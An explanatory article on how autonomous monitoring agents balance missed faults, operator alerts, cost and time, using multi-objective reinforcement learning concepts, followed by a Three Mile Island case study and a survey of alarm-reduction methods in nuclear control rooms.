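# How Autonomous Agents Trade Safety Against Operator Alerts, Cost and Time in Nuclear Monitoring and Other Critical Systems

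## How an agent can weigh several objectives

Operators run a nuclear power plant from a control room, where instruments show temperatures, pressures, coolant flow and radiation levels around the reactor. A monitoring agent is software that reads those instruments continuously and decides by itself when to alert an operator. Some agents also recommend an action, such as reducing power or sending someone to inspect a pump.

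An agent of this kind has several objectives, each with its own unit. It should miss few faults (misses per 1,000 faults) and send few alerts (alerts per shift), since every alert takes an operator away from other work. It should keep any release of radiation as small as possible (becquerels of radioactivity). It should also save money (dollars) and time (hours), and a shutdown over a fault that doesn't exist wastes a great deal of both.

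In general, no setting of the agent is best on all five measures. For example, an agent that reacts to weaker signs of trouble catches more faults but also raises more false alarms, which are alerts sent when nothing is wrong. Somebody has to decide how much of one objective to give up for another. They can express that decision as weights, limits or a ranking, and each can lead to a different choice from the same options.

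### Four policies, two measures

Suppose the designers can choose among four policies, where a policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation. The figures are hypothetical and leave out radiation, money and time to keep the arithmetic short.

| Policy | Alerts per shift | Misses per 1,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 10 |
| D | 22 | 7 |

B and D miss the same number of faults, but B sends ten fewer alerts. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so B dominates D. A also dominates D. The designers can therefore drop D without knowing which objective matters more. Among A, B and C, options with fewer misses send more alerts, so none dominates another. These three make up the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates.

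Alerts and misses are incommensurable, meaning they share no common unit of measure, but we could still compare B with D. Two options are incomparable only when neither is better and they are not equally good.

It is harder to tell whether A and C are incomparable. Pareto dominance does not rank them, but an experienced shift supervisor might. One test is to improve A slightly, from 20 alerts to 19. If she thought A and C equally good, she should now prefer A. If she still cannot choose, she did not think them equal, and the two may be incomparable for her. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, make the same distinction between being equally satisfied with an apple or a banana and having no preference at all, as some philosophers think happens with justice and mercy. The agent has to run some policy on every shift, whether the supervisor finds A and C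 equal or incomparable.

### A reward with several parts

The usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define the version with several objectives by six parts. In a control room they would be:

- the states, such as the condition of the plant and how busy the operators are
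- the actions, such as staying silent, sending an alert or recommending a shutdown
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action
- the probability of each starting state
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less
- a reward **r** at each step, which is a list (a vector) of numbers, one for each objective.

Only the reward differs from an ordinary MDP, where it is a single number. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total, **V** = E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …], and this too is a list. Costs enter as negative rewards. A pair such as (20, 1) is a simplified value of this kind, with averages in place of discounted totals. (A real agent sees instrument readings and has to infer the fault behind them, so a full model would also include what it cannot observe.)

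Scoring each policy with a single number ranks all policies from worst to best, but scoring them with a list of numbers ranks them only in part, as A and C show. To complete the ranking, the designers need a utility function, which turns the outcomes on all the objectives into one number. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) allows the list to be reduced to one reward if it is known how a particular person or use combines the objectives. It also models experts who face the same situation with different private weights. Two supervisors who weight the objectives differently could agree on every figure in the table above and still want different agents.

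### A price on each miss

A weighted sum is the simplest utility function. Let w be the number of extra alerts per shift that the plant would accept in order to have one fewer miss per 1,000 faults. The cost of a policy is then its alerts plus w times its misses:

- A costs 20 + w
- B costs 12 + 7w
- C costs 2 + 10w.

No value of w makes B the best policy. B has a lower total than A only if 12 + 7w is less than 20 + w, which requires w below 1.33. It has a lower total than C only if 12 + 7w is less than 2 + 10w, which requires w above 3.33. C has the lowest total when w is under 2, and A has the lowest when w is over 2. At exactly 2, A and C both total 22, and B totals 26.

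So B is on the Pareto front, but no weighted sum will select it. On a graph of alerts against misses, the straight line from C to A passes through 12 alerts and 5 misses. B, with 7 misses, lies on the worse side of that line, and a weighted sum selects only policies on the outer edge. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a basic limit of linear weights, since no choice of weights can select a policy in a concave stretch of the front.

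A compromise between two objectives can be a sensible choice even if no weighting of them would rank it first. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) describes a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with some of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it keeps two groups of clients partly satisfied, even if no pair of mineral prices would make it the most profitable. A control room might likewise need a compromise if operators find 20 alerts a shift unworkable and the safety department refuses to accept 10 misses.

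Weighted sums remain popular because they are convenient. With fixed weights, the agent can add up its weighted rewards at each step and learn from the total. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) treats this as equivalent to ordinary learning with one reward, so every standard algorithm applies.

### Limits and rankings

A constraint is a limit on one objective that a policy must meet before the others are considered. If the plant allows at most 8 misses per 1,000 faults and then wants the fewest alerts, the limit excludes C, and B is the best choice, with 12 alerts to A's 20. If the plant instead allows at most 15 alerts a shift and then wants the fewest misses, B is again the best choice.

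Somebody still has to choose the limit on misses, and that choice determines the policy. With a limit of 6 the plant gets A, and with a limit of 10 it gets C. This method also gives no credit for reducing misses further once a policy is within the limit, so B, with 7 misses, would tie with an otherwise identical policy with 3 if both met the limit.

A lexicographic order ranks the objectives strictly, and a lower one only breaks ties left by a higher one. If safety ranks first, the agent selects A, which has the fewest misses. Alerts don't affect the choice because no other policy has only 1 miss. A fifth policy with 0.9 misses would beat A even with 500 alerts a shift, which few operators would want. Designers therefore often add slack, a loss that they allow on the higher objective so that the lower one can improve. With a slack of 6 misses, every policy with up to 7 misses is eligible,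 and the agent selects B because it has the fewest alerts of these. A slack of 5 would still select A and a slack of 9 would select C, so slack is another way to set an exchange rate between misses and alerts. The ranking may also change with the situation, as when a car puts its driver's fatigue above travel time only once the driver is tired.

For a short fixed list, a large weight can reproduce a strict ranking. At w = 7, the weighted sum ranks the four policies A, B, D, C, which is the safety-first order. This fails once policies can differ by tiny amounts, because for any weight, some reduction in misses is too small to outweigh one more alert. Hand-designed scoring rules can fail even when the differences are large. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a system that trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, scores each idea on nine yes-or-no criteria, five of them primary. If an idea meets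 at least four of the primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria met. Otherwise, its reward is the number met out of all nine. By that formula, an idea that meets all five primary criteria earns 5, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria earns 7, which reverses the intended ranking.

### Choosing by lot

The agent could also choose at random between A and C in the table at the start of each shift, running A with probability 5/9 and C with probability 4/9. It would average 12 alerts (5/9 × 20 + 4/9 × 2) and 5 misses (5/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 10). This is better than B, which has the same number of alerts but 7 misses.

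Under an average limit of 8 misses, the lottery does even better. Running A with probability 2/9 and C with probability 7/9 averages 8 misses and 6 alerts, which is half as many alerts as B. Roijers and colleagues show that whenever a designer allows such mixtures, combinations of the policies that weighted sums can find will match or beat every other policy on the front, so there would be no reason to choose B.

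Under the second lottery, seven shifts in nine run at 10 misses per 1,000 faults, which is over the limit, though the averages don't show this. Hayes and colleagues explain that if people care about results over many runs, it makes sense to average the outcomes first and then apply the utility function. If they care about each run, as a patient cares about one treatment, the utility function should apply to each outcome before any averaging. For example, a commuter can make up for a late day with an early one if the employer is relaxed, but not if every late arrival brings a fine. A plant whose limit applies to every shift is in the second case, so B is still its best choice.

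Hayes and colleagues also rule out random policies for a dam if one of the possible draws opens the gates and drains the reservoir. Roijers and colleagues have similar doubts about choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss. The researcher Csaba Szepesvári raises a practical objection in his blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), which is that it is hard to get people to accept randomisation because it raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explanation. Recording the pseudorandom numbers would let investigators replay the draw, but it would not explain why a particular shift had the less sensitive agent.

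A fixed rota avoids the lottery. Running A for five shifts and then C for four gives the same average as the first lottery, provided that faults are equally likely on all nine shifts. The rota is still awkward to defend after a missed fault on a C shift. A switch made for a reason, such as running A during start-up and C in steady operation, would be easier to defend, and the choice would then belong in the policy itself.

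### Why most alerts are false

The alert counts in the table don't separate real alerts from false ones. The proportion of each depends heavily on the base rate, which is the fraction of the agent's checks in which a fault is present.

C misses 10 faults in 1,000, so it detects 99% of them. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of fault-free checks, and a fault is present at 1 check in 10,000, then over a million checks the agent will catch 99 of the 100 faults and raise 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 checks. Of its 10,098 alerts, 99 will be real, or about 1 in 100.

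An agent that is "99% accurate" in both senses is therefore wrong in about 99 of every 100 alerts. Catching all 100 faults would raise the share of real alerts only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to about half.

The base rate is also needed to interpret the exchange rate w. If the agent checks the plant 200 times a shift, C sends about 2 alerts a shift, as in the table, and a fault occurs once in 50 shifts, so 1,000 faults take 50,000 shifts. Over that time, A catches 9 faults that C would miss and sends 900,000 more alerts, which is 100,000 for each additional fault caught. The tie between A and C at w = 2 therefore corresponds to 100,000 alerts per missed fault. This is 50,000 times the value of w because alerts are measured over shifts and misses over faults. That many alerts might be reasonable for a fault that threatens the reactor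 core, but it would be absurd for a sticking valve with a backup.

### When to send an alert

A designer who can assign a loss to false alarms and to missed faults can calculate a threshold for each alert. Let p be the probability of a fault given the latest readings, F the loss from a false alarm, and M the loss from a miss. Correct decisions are assumed to have zero loss.

If the agent sends an alert, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it stays silent, the expected cost is pM. Alerting is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to:

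p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the agent should alert whenever the probability of a fault is above 1%. An alert from C has a 0.98% chance of being real, so it falls just below that threshold and would be worth sending only if a miss were more than 101 times as bad as a false alarm. The rule also agrees with the earlier calculation about A and C. One in 100,000 of the alerts that A adds is real, so they are worth sending only if a miss is at least about 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

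The rule works only if p is reliable, and p is hard to estimate for faults that rarely happen. The rule also assumes that F is fixed, so that the fortieth false alarm of a shift does as much harm as the first. That is doubtful, because an operator with a full screen has less attention to spare, and false alarms change how people respond to later alerts. Suppose a miss does 150 times as much harm as the first false alarm. The threshold is then 1/151, or 0.66%, and the agent should send C's alerts. If the harm from a false alarm doubles during a busy hour, the threshold rises to 2/152, or 1.3%, and the agent should hold the same alerts back. An agent that follows the simple rule will therefore send too many alerts when operators are least able to deal with them. A better rule has to account for how many alerts the agent has already sent.

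### Is one reward number enough?

Researchers have long argued about whether an agent needs separate objectives at all. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be treated as maximising the expected total of one number received over time. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a different and broader proposal, that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities will arise in an agent that learns to maximise a single reward in a rich enough environment. They discuss conflicting objectives only briefly. They write that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they treat multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions do not usually carry over to other problems.

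Vamplew and colleagues replied with *Scalar reward is not enough*. They reverse the point about special cases: a single reward is a list of length one, so methods for lists also cover single rewards, but not the reverse. Weighted combinations leave out policies like B. They also object that the engineers who would set the weights are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not be accountable for the result. Their example is a self-driving car that must limit travel time, energy use and harm to people, animals and property. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Silver and colleagues are mainly explaining where abilities come from, and an agent could become very capable by maximising a badly chosen reward.

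The strongest case for the single number comes from Bowling and colleagues, who worked out exactly when it suffices. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that one reward (with a discount that may vary from step to step) can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
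- Transitivity: preferences do not go round in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: if one gamble is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event in front of two histories scales the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that event.

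Incommensurable units do not violate any of these. A plant with five objectives and a firm price for each satisfies all five axioms.

A limit on averages, however, can violate independence. Suppose the plant allows an average of at most 8 misses and, within that limit, prefers the policy with the fewest alerts. It prefers B to C, because C breaks the limit. Now suppose a fair coin decides each shift between A and one other policy. If the other policy is B, the average is 16 alerts and 4 misses. If it is C, the average is 11 alerts and 5.5 misses. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the plant prefers the one with C, and mixing in A has reversed its preference. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case for constrained MDPs in general.

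Strict rankings of objectives violate continuity, which requires some lottery between the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. When safety ranks first, A is better than B and B is better than C. A lottery that runs A one time in three and C otherwise averages 7 misses, the same as B, and 8 alerts, fewer than B, so the lottery is better. With any smaller chance of A, the average number of misses rises above 7 and B is better, so no probability makes the two equally good.

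A defender of the single reward can answer that these reversals expose a fault in the goal. They can argue that a limit is a rough substitute for a steeply rising penalty, and that a designer who penalized each actual outcome, instead of limiting an average, would satisfy independence and continuity. This reply is fair, and probably right for some limits. But safety rules often limit a rate, and an agent in a regulated plant has to obey the existing rule.

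*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains why a well-chosen penalty on misses generally cannot replace the limit, and the table gives an example. With lotteries allowed, the best policy under an average limit of 8 misses runs A on 2/9 of shifts and C on the rest. The matching penalty is w = 2, at which A, C and every lottery between them have the same cost, 22. An agent that minimises this cost could therefore run C on every shift and break the limit.

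Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce a multi-objective ranking of all policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. Such a reward cannot reproduce limits on objectives or strict rankings of them, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets. However, the paper also shows that for any single policy that does not use chance or memory, some reward makes it optimal. The plant could therefore get policy B by rewarding the agent for doing whatever B would do.

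However, someone can write that reward only after finding B and choosing it, which means they have already weighed the objectives. Skalse and Abate have another reason to care about the whole ranking. In a complex task, a learning program seldom reaches the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies it does reach.

Work since 2025 has focused less on the number of objectives. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025), which is about living things, accepts that a fixed function can combine many drives into one number. It argues that the difficulty comes from drives that act as limits, such as keeping risk survivable while gathering food. For agents that learn from human preferences, *LEMUR* (2026) criticises the standard method of fitting a single reward to people's comparisons, because this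 can blur separate criteria together. It learns a list of rewards from the comparisons instead. Most earlier multi-objective research took that list as given.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) identifies an overlooked drawback of keeping the objectives separate. When the utility function is not a weighted sum, the right action can depend on the rewards already received, as with an agent that should become more sparing with alerts after sending many. Such an agent must keep receiving its rewards after deployment. A monitoring agent can count its own alerts but not its misses, because a miss is a fault it did not detect, and operators may discover it weeks later or never.

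Vamplew and Foale suggest that the agent use a learned estimate of the missing rewards and train with it from the start. In their small example, an agent that sees its true rewards scores 4 every time. If it keeps the same policy but receives only estimates, its average drops to 2. An agent trained with the estimates scores 3.

In practice the two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Roijers and colleagues accept that whoever finally picks a policy combines the objectives into a single judgement, even if the weighing happens only in that person's head. The camps still disagree about when this happens and who does it. With a single reward, an engineer sets the weights before seeing what they lead to, then adjusts them until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this a semi-blind process. They cite two studies of an agent that controls a wet clutch,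 a mechanical part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one hand-made reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions and found better policies.

They also consider what an agent can report after something goes wrong. In their example, a robot with a single reward breaks a vase and can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected value by 3.451. If it had separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting a dog by 0.5%. After a missed fault in a control room, a report that separated the objectives in this way would let investigators check whether the agent had misjudged the probability of the fault or the plant had set the penalty for an alert too high.

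## Three Mile Island, 1979: more than 100 alarms in minutes

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators didn't realise this for about two hours. Their control room had more than 750 alarms, and about 100 of them went off in the first few minutes. Nobody had ranked the alarms by importance or decided how many an operator could handle at once.

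Most of the evidence comes from two inquiries that year. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny commission after its chairman John Kemeny, produced a report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, also investigated, and its staff drafted *Human Factors* (1979), which relies heavily on the Essex Corporation's evaluation of the control room. The NRC later published that evaluation as NUREG/CR-1270.

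### How the reactor lost its water

Water circulated through the reactor in a closed loop. It took heat from the fuel to the steam generators, where it passed the heat to a second loop that drove the turbine. High pressure kept the water in the first loop liquid. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, controlled that pressure. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened if the pressure rose too far. If the relief valve stuck open, operators could close a second valve, the block valve, on the same pipe.

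The accident began when the steam generators lost their water supply, probably because of a fault in the equipment that purified it. The first loop could no longer get rid of its heat, so its pressure rose, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. The shutdown stopped the chain reaction, but the fuel kept producing heat from radioactive decay and still needed cooling. The pressure then fell, and the valve should have closed about 13 seconds into the accident, but it stayed open.

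A red light on the control panel went out at that moment, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the control system was signaling the valve to open. The plant had installed the light after the same valve failed open in March 1978, with a label that suggested it showed the valve's actual position.

Emergency high-pressure injection pumps started automatically and sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the loop. About two minutes into the accident, the operators took manual control and cut the flow. For most of the next hour and a half, the net flow was about 25 gallons a minute. The Kemeny commission found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

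The operators cut the flow because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. They had been trained to treat that level as a measure of the water in the whole loop, and plant documents strongly warned them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because it needs a cushion of steam to control the pressure. But the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, and steam forming elsewhere in the loop pushed water up towards it, so the level rose as the loop emptied. The falling pressure was consistent with a leak, but the operators did not apply the emergency procedure for a leak because it described low pressure together with a low pressurizer level.

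The operators had to keep the core covered with water and keep the pressurizer from filling. The plant had no instrument that directly measured the water level in the reactor, but it had a gauge and a firm limit for the pressurizer. The operators kept to that limit, which left too little water to cover the core.

Eight minutes into the accident, the operators also discovered that valves on the backup water supply to the steam generators were closed, possibly since a test two days earlier. An out-of-service tag hanging on the panel had hidden the indicator light. The closed valves did not directly cause the accident, according to the NRC draft, but they may have distracted the operators from the leak.

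The leak also left signs. Water from the relief valve flowed into a drain tank, and between 10 and 15 minutes into the accident an operator checked the tank and found it full. At about 15 minutes its rupture disc, a seal designed to burst under pressure, gave way. The pressure in the reactor building rose and an alarm sounded. The shift supervisor from Unit 1 saw that the tank was empty, and he and the operators correctly worked out that the disc had burst. However, a safety valve next to the relief valve had probably been leaking into the same tank for months. They concluded that this leak had nearly filled the tank and that one brief opening of the relief valve had filled the rest.

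The pipe leading from the relief valve was hot too. The operators checked it periodically and saw temperatures as high as 285°F. They apparently believed that a valve stuck open would heat the pipe to over 500°F, but the real maximum was nearer 300°F, because the steam cooled as it expanded through the valve. They attributed the heat to the old leak and the valve's brief opening.

Almost two hours into the accident, a shift supervisor coming on duty noticed that the pipe from the relief valve was at 229°F, about 25°F hotter than the pipe from the neighbouring safety valve. He correctly concluded that the relief valve was open, and the crew closed the block valve.

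Much of the core was not covered by water for long periods before the crew restored stable cooling. The Kemeny commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on around 90% of the fuel rods. It also estimated that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped the plant, while about 500,000 times as much remained inside the cooling loop. It expected the accident to cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the plant could be refurbished, but Unit 2 never ran again.

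### An alarm system without priorities

A hundred alarms in five minutes would be one every three seconds, which is too fast for operators to read them, let alone investigate. The Kemeny commission found that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant alarms and pick out the important ones. Many alarms were also hard to read from where the operators normally stood.

The horn made this worse. Operators could silence it by acknowledging the alarms, but then they would have lost track of which alarms had come on and which had cleared, so they left it sounding for some time. When U.S. Representative Carr later asked the operator Edward Frederick whether there had been any way to shut off the noise and think, Frederick said no.

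A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 of the control room's 750 alarms, about 7%, were always lit, even on ordinary days. An operator looking for a new problem had to find it among dozens of lights that had been on for hours or weeks.

The leaking safety valve had a similar effect. The leak heated the pipe from the relief valve to about 180°F, not far below its alarm setting of 200°F, and operators had to pump out the drain tank about once a shift. A plant procedure required them to close the block valve when the pipe was above 130°F, but they had left it open for weeks at higher temperatures. The readings correctly indicated a leak, but they led operators to see a hot pipe and a filling tank as normal. Those were two of the three symptoms the emergency procedure listed for a stuck relief valve. The third was the valve's failure to close, which the indicator light concealed.

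A computer printed the alarms in the order they occurred, which might have helped the operators work out what had happened first, but the Kemeny commission found that the printer was running more than an hour and a half behind events. It also jammed and lost some of the record. Investigators later got much of their data from a recorder that US rules did not require plants to have. Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, had installed it for the plant's start-up and never removed it.

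The layout of the panels added to the operators' work. The drain tank's instruments and alarms were behind the main panel, about 50 feet from the operators' normal position. The instruments showed only current values, so an operator who walked round could not tell whether the tank had filled in one burst or was filling steadily. Essex found that the controls for the backup water supply did not follow the arrangement of the pumps and valves in the plant, so operators had to find them from memory or by searching. Several instruments also went off scale during the accident.

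Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, recognised at the design stage that too many alarms would be dangerous, but never resolved the problem. It also didn't systematically assess how well the control room would work in a serious accident. A year before the accident, one operator wrote that the alarm system was "so poorly designed that it contributes little in the analysis of a casualty", meaning an accident. The Kemeny commission also reported that an operator complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and that the utility took no corrective action.

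The commission suggested that the designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which happen so fast that automatic systems have to deal with them and an overloaded operator makes little difference. A small leak develops slowly, giving operators time to help or to make things worse. Regulators also concentrated on large breaks, although a major government study of reactor safety had found in 1974 that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. The commission said that, by the study's figures, an accident like this one should have been expected during the 400 reactor-years of US operation up to 1979.

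### Would fewer alarms have prevented the damage?

Fewer alarms alone would probably not have changed the outcome. The operators cut the emergency flow at two minutes because of what they had learned about the pressurizer. They then checked the drain tank and the pipe temperature, and they noticed the alarm for pressure in the reactor building. They saw several important signs of the leak and found a harmless explanation for each. With fewer alarms, they would still have had a misleading valve light, a rising water level and a procedure that did not fit the accident.

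In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier. As at Three Mile Island, the pressure fell while the pressurizer level rose, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency flow. The introduction to Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an account by the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse, describes the first twenty minutes of the two events as virtually identical. Derivan then recognised the problem, and the block valve was closed in time to avoid serious consequences. The crew also had more time because the reactor was at only 9% power. Two crews in different control rooms made the same initial mistake, which suggests that their shared beliefs about the pressurizer mattered more than either alarm panel.

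Earlier warnings could have corrected those beliefs. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in a memo that the same error could be very serious in other circumstances, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another utility, raised similar concerns. None of these warnings reached the operators who needed them. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers.

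The NRC draft's strongest conclusions are about better instruments. It concludes that an indicator of the valve's true position would probably have led operators to close the block valve well before any core damage. It also finds it reasonable to expect that they would have kept the emergency pumps running if they had had a direct measurement of the water in the reactor. Both instruments would have added information to the control room. The draft describes the alarms as hampering the operators and adding to the confusion, but not as causing the damage.

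Still, the alarms could plausibly have delayed the diagnosis. The supervisor who solved the problem had not been there for the first hour of alarms, and he needed only to compare two temperatures. Perhaps the original crew would have made the same comparison with more time to think. But he also had not spent two hours blaming the old leak, so his success does not show whether the alarms or that assumption delayed the crew.

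The Kemeny commission concluded that the operators' actions turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but that poor training, confusing procedures, ignored warnings and a deficient control room all contributed to those actions. Its members disagreed about whether plants needed completely modern control rooms, but agreed that a few fairly cheap improvements could have made the accident much easier to manage.

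### What an alarm filter would have had to keep

A filter that removed the wrong alarms could have made the accident harder to diagnose. For example, designers might reasonably hide any alarm that normally follows a shutdown. Even a relief valve that opens briefly and closes again heats its pipe and sends water to the drain tank, so this rule could have hidden both symptoms that the operators still had a chance of recognising. A filter that relied on the indicator light would have been even more likely to hide them, because it would have treated the valve as closed.

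The signals in the table would have needed to stay visible. The last column is a suggestion based on the sequence of events.

| Signal | How the operators interpreted it | What the filter would have needed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hot pipe below the relief valve | An old leak and one brief opening | Keep the alarm if the pipe fails to cool, or stays hotter than the pipe beside it |
| Drain tank filling, then bursting | A tank already nearly full | Show the trend since shutdown on the main panel |
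| Rising pressure in the reactor building | A result of the burst tank | Keep the alarm and link it to a possible leak |
| Falling reactor pressure with a rising pressurizer level | Too much water in the loop | Combine the two readings in one high-priority alarm |
| Emergency flow far below its full rate | A necessary correction | Keep a warning on display until the reactor has enough pressure and water |

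The first two signals become stronger evidence the longer they last. A hot pipe is expected a minute after shutdown, but after ten minutes it is much stronger evidence of an open valve. A fixed list of important and unimportant alarms would miss this, because an alarm's priority should rise as it persists.

The filter would also have needed at least one new alarm. The control room displayed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but no display showed directly that the water was turning to steam at those values. A computer could have detected this by comparing the temperature with the boiling point at that pressure. The operators had no specific training on the danger of boiling in the core, so the alarm would have needed to include an instruction to keep the emergency pumps running.

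Even with all of this in place, the filter would have had to allow for more than one fault. The closed valves on the backup water supply were a separate problem that also needed prompt action. If the display had shown only alarms about the leak, the operators might have taken longer than eight minutes to discover the closed valves.

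## Reducing alarms in nuclear control rooms: methods and simulator tests

A conventional alarm sounds when one instrument reading crosses a fixed limit, called the setpoint. Designers usually choose setpoints for a plant running steadily at full power. When a reactor shuts down, hundreds of readings can leave their usual range within minutes, mostly because the plant is shutting down as it should.

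EPRI's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), a report from the US power industry's research institute, describes a plant where an uncomplicated shutdown sets off about 125 alarms in ten minutes, a third of all those on the panels. It also cites records of four shutdowns at two US plants, each with between 127 and 520 alarm events, counting both new alarms and alarms that cleared. By that measure, the number of alarms in the first minutes at Three Mile Island was not unusual.

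Simple rules can remove many of these alarms, but each rule relies on an assumption about the plant and can hide a fault that violates it.

### Rules for removing alarms

Delays and deadbands reduce repeated alarms from readings that hover around a setpoint. Suppose a tank has a high-level alarm at 80%, and ripples on the surface push the reading back and forth across that line. With a ten-second delay, the alarm sounds only if the reading stays above 80% for ten seconds. With a deadband of three percentage points, the alarm does not clear until the reading falls below 77%, so it sounds once instead of dozens of times.

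The delay would also suppress the alarm for a real five-second surge, which might be the first sign of a valve that sometimes sticks. The deadband would merge two separate rises into one alarm if the level fell only to 78% between them, so an operator who had dealt with the first rise would get no new alarm for the second.

Another rule compares the sensors' readings. If three thermometers measure the same pipe and one reading differs from the other two, the system can ignore it. This prevents false alarms from a broken sensor, but if a technician has miscalibrated two of the three in the same way, the system will discard the only correct reading.

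Many messages on an alarm panel, such as "pump running", only describe the state of the plant. According to Power Magazine, an alarm should signal only conditions that require operator action, so designers often move status messages to a separate display. But the same message can be routine one day and a warning another. For example, an emergency pump that starts unexpectedly may be responding to a leak.

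Suppression by plant mode switches off alarms that do not indicate a fault in the plant's current mode. Low steam pressure is a fault at full power but normal during start-up, so the system can suppress the low-pressure alarm until start-up ends. But a pipe break during start-up also lowers the pressure, and suppressing the alarm would hide the break. The alarm would also stay off at full power if the system failed to register the change of mode.

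The rules described so far target nuisance alarms, which have no operational importance. Other rules target alarms that are true but redundant because they repeat what operators already know. For example, if the water level in a steam generator passes a high limit and then a higher one, the system can drop the first alarm. Operators then lose the time between the two alarms, which would have shown how fast the water was rising.

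A more powerful rule suppresses any alarm that follows from another. When a pump stops, the flow in its pipe falls, so the system can display "pump stopped" and leave out "low flow". But if a standby pump starts with its outlet valve closed, the flow stays low, and the suppressed alarm might have been the clearest sign that the backup had failed. A safer version would suppress the low-flow alarm only for the time the standby pump normally needs to restore the flow.

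A few rules add alarms. For example, the system can sound an alarm if a control rod has not fully entered the reactor within a set time after a shutdown. Operators reading hundreds of messages can easily fail to notice that an expected one is missing. These added alarms make up for some of the information that suppression removes, but they also increase the total that the designers were trying to reduce.

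### Ranking, dimming and hiding

Prioritization keeps every alarm but marks the urgent ones by colour, sound or position. Process industries aim to rank about 5% of alarms as high priority, 15% as medium and 80% as low, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* Designers tend to rank too many as high. Hills's dissertation compared a company's alarm records with industry standards and found high priority assigned five to six times as often as the standard allowed.

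Designers normally fix alarm priorities in advance, but EPRI points out that an alarm's urgency depends on what else is happening. Low oil pressure in a backup pump can reasonably have a low priority while the main pump is running. If the main pump fails, the same alarm may become the most important one in the control room, but a fixed ranking would still give it low priority.

Once a rule has judged an alarm unimportant, the designers must decide what to do with it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), also known as NUREG/CR-6691, distinguishes three options:

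- Filtering deletes the alarm, and operators cannot get it back.
- Suppression takes it off the main display but lets operators call it up.
- Dynamic prioritisation dims it, in effect, by moving it to a separate low-priority list without a sound.

Filtering removes the most clutter, but its rule has to be right in every situation, including those nobody foresaw. Suppression lets operators recover from a bad rule if they have a reason to check the suppressed alarms. Dimming doesn't require them to suspect a problem, but they have to search past unimportant alarms to find the important ones, and an alarm for a real fault can go unread at the bottom of a long list.

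EPRI suggests a simple form of dimming for the minutes after a shutdown. Its researchers compared the records of three shutdowns at one site and collected the alarms that had occurred in at least two of them. A display can then highlight the alarms outside this set while still showing operators every alarm. However, it would not highlight a familiar alarm with an unfamiliar cause, as could have happened with the hot pipe at Three Mile Island.

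The highlighted list is also cheap, whereas EPRI reports that a full review of a plant's alarms typically costs at least $200,000 to $300,000 and takes a lot of experienced staff's time. EPRI gives this as the main reason US plants with digital systems had seldom used them to reduce alarms. Digital systems also make it so easy to add alarms that a plant can end up with more than before.

### How many alarms are too many?

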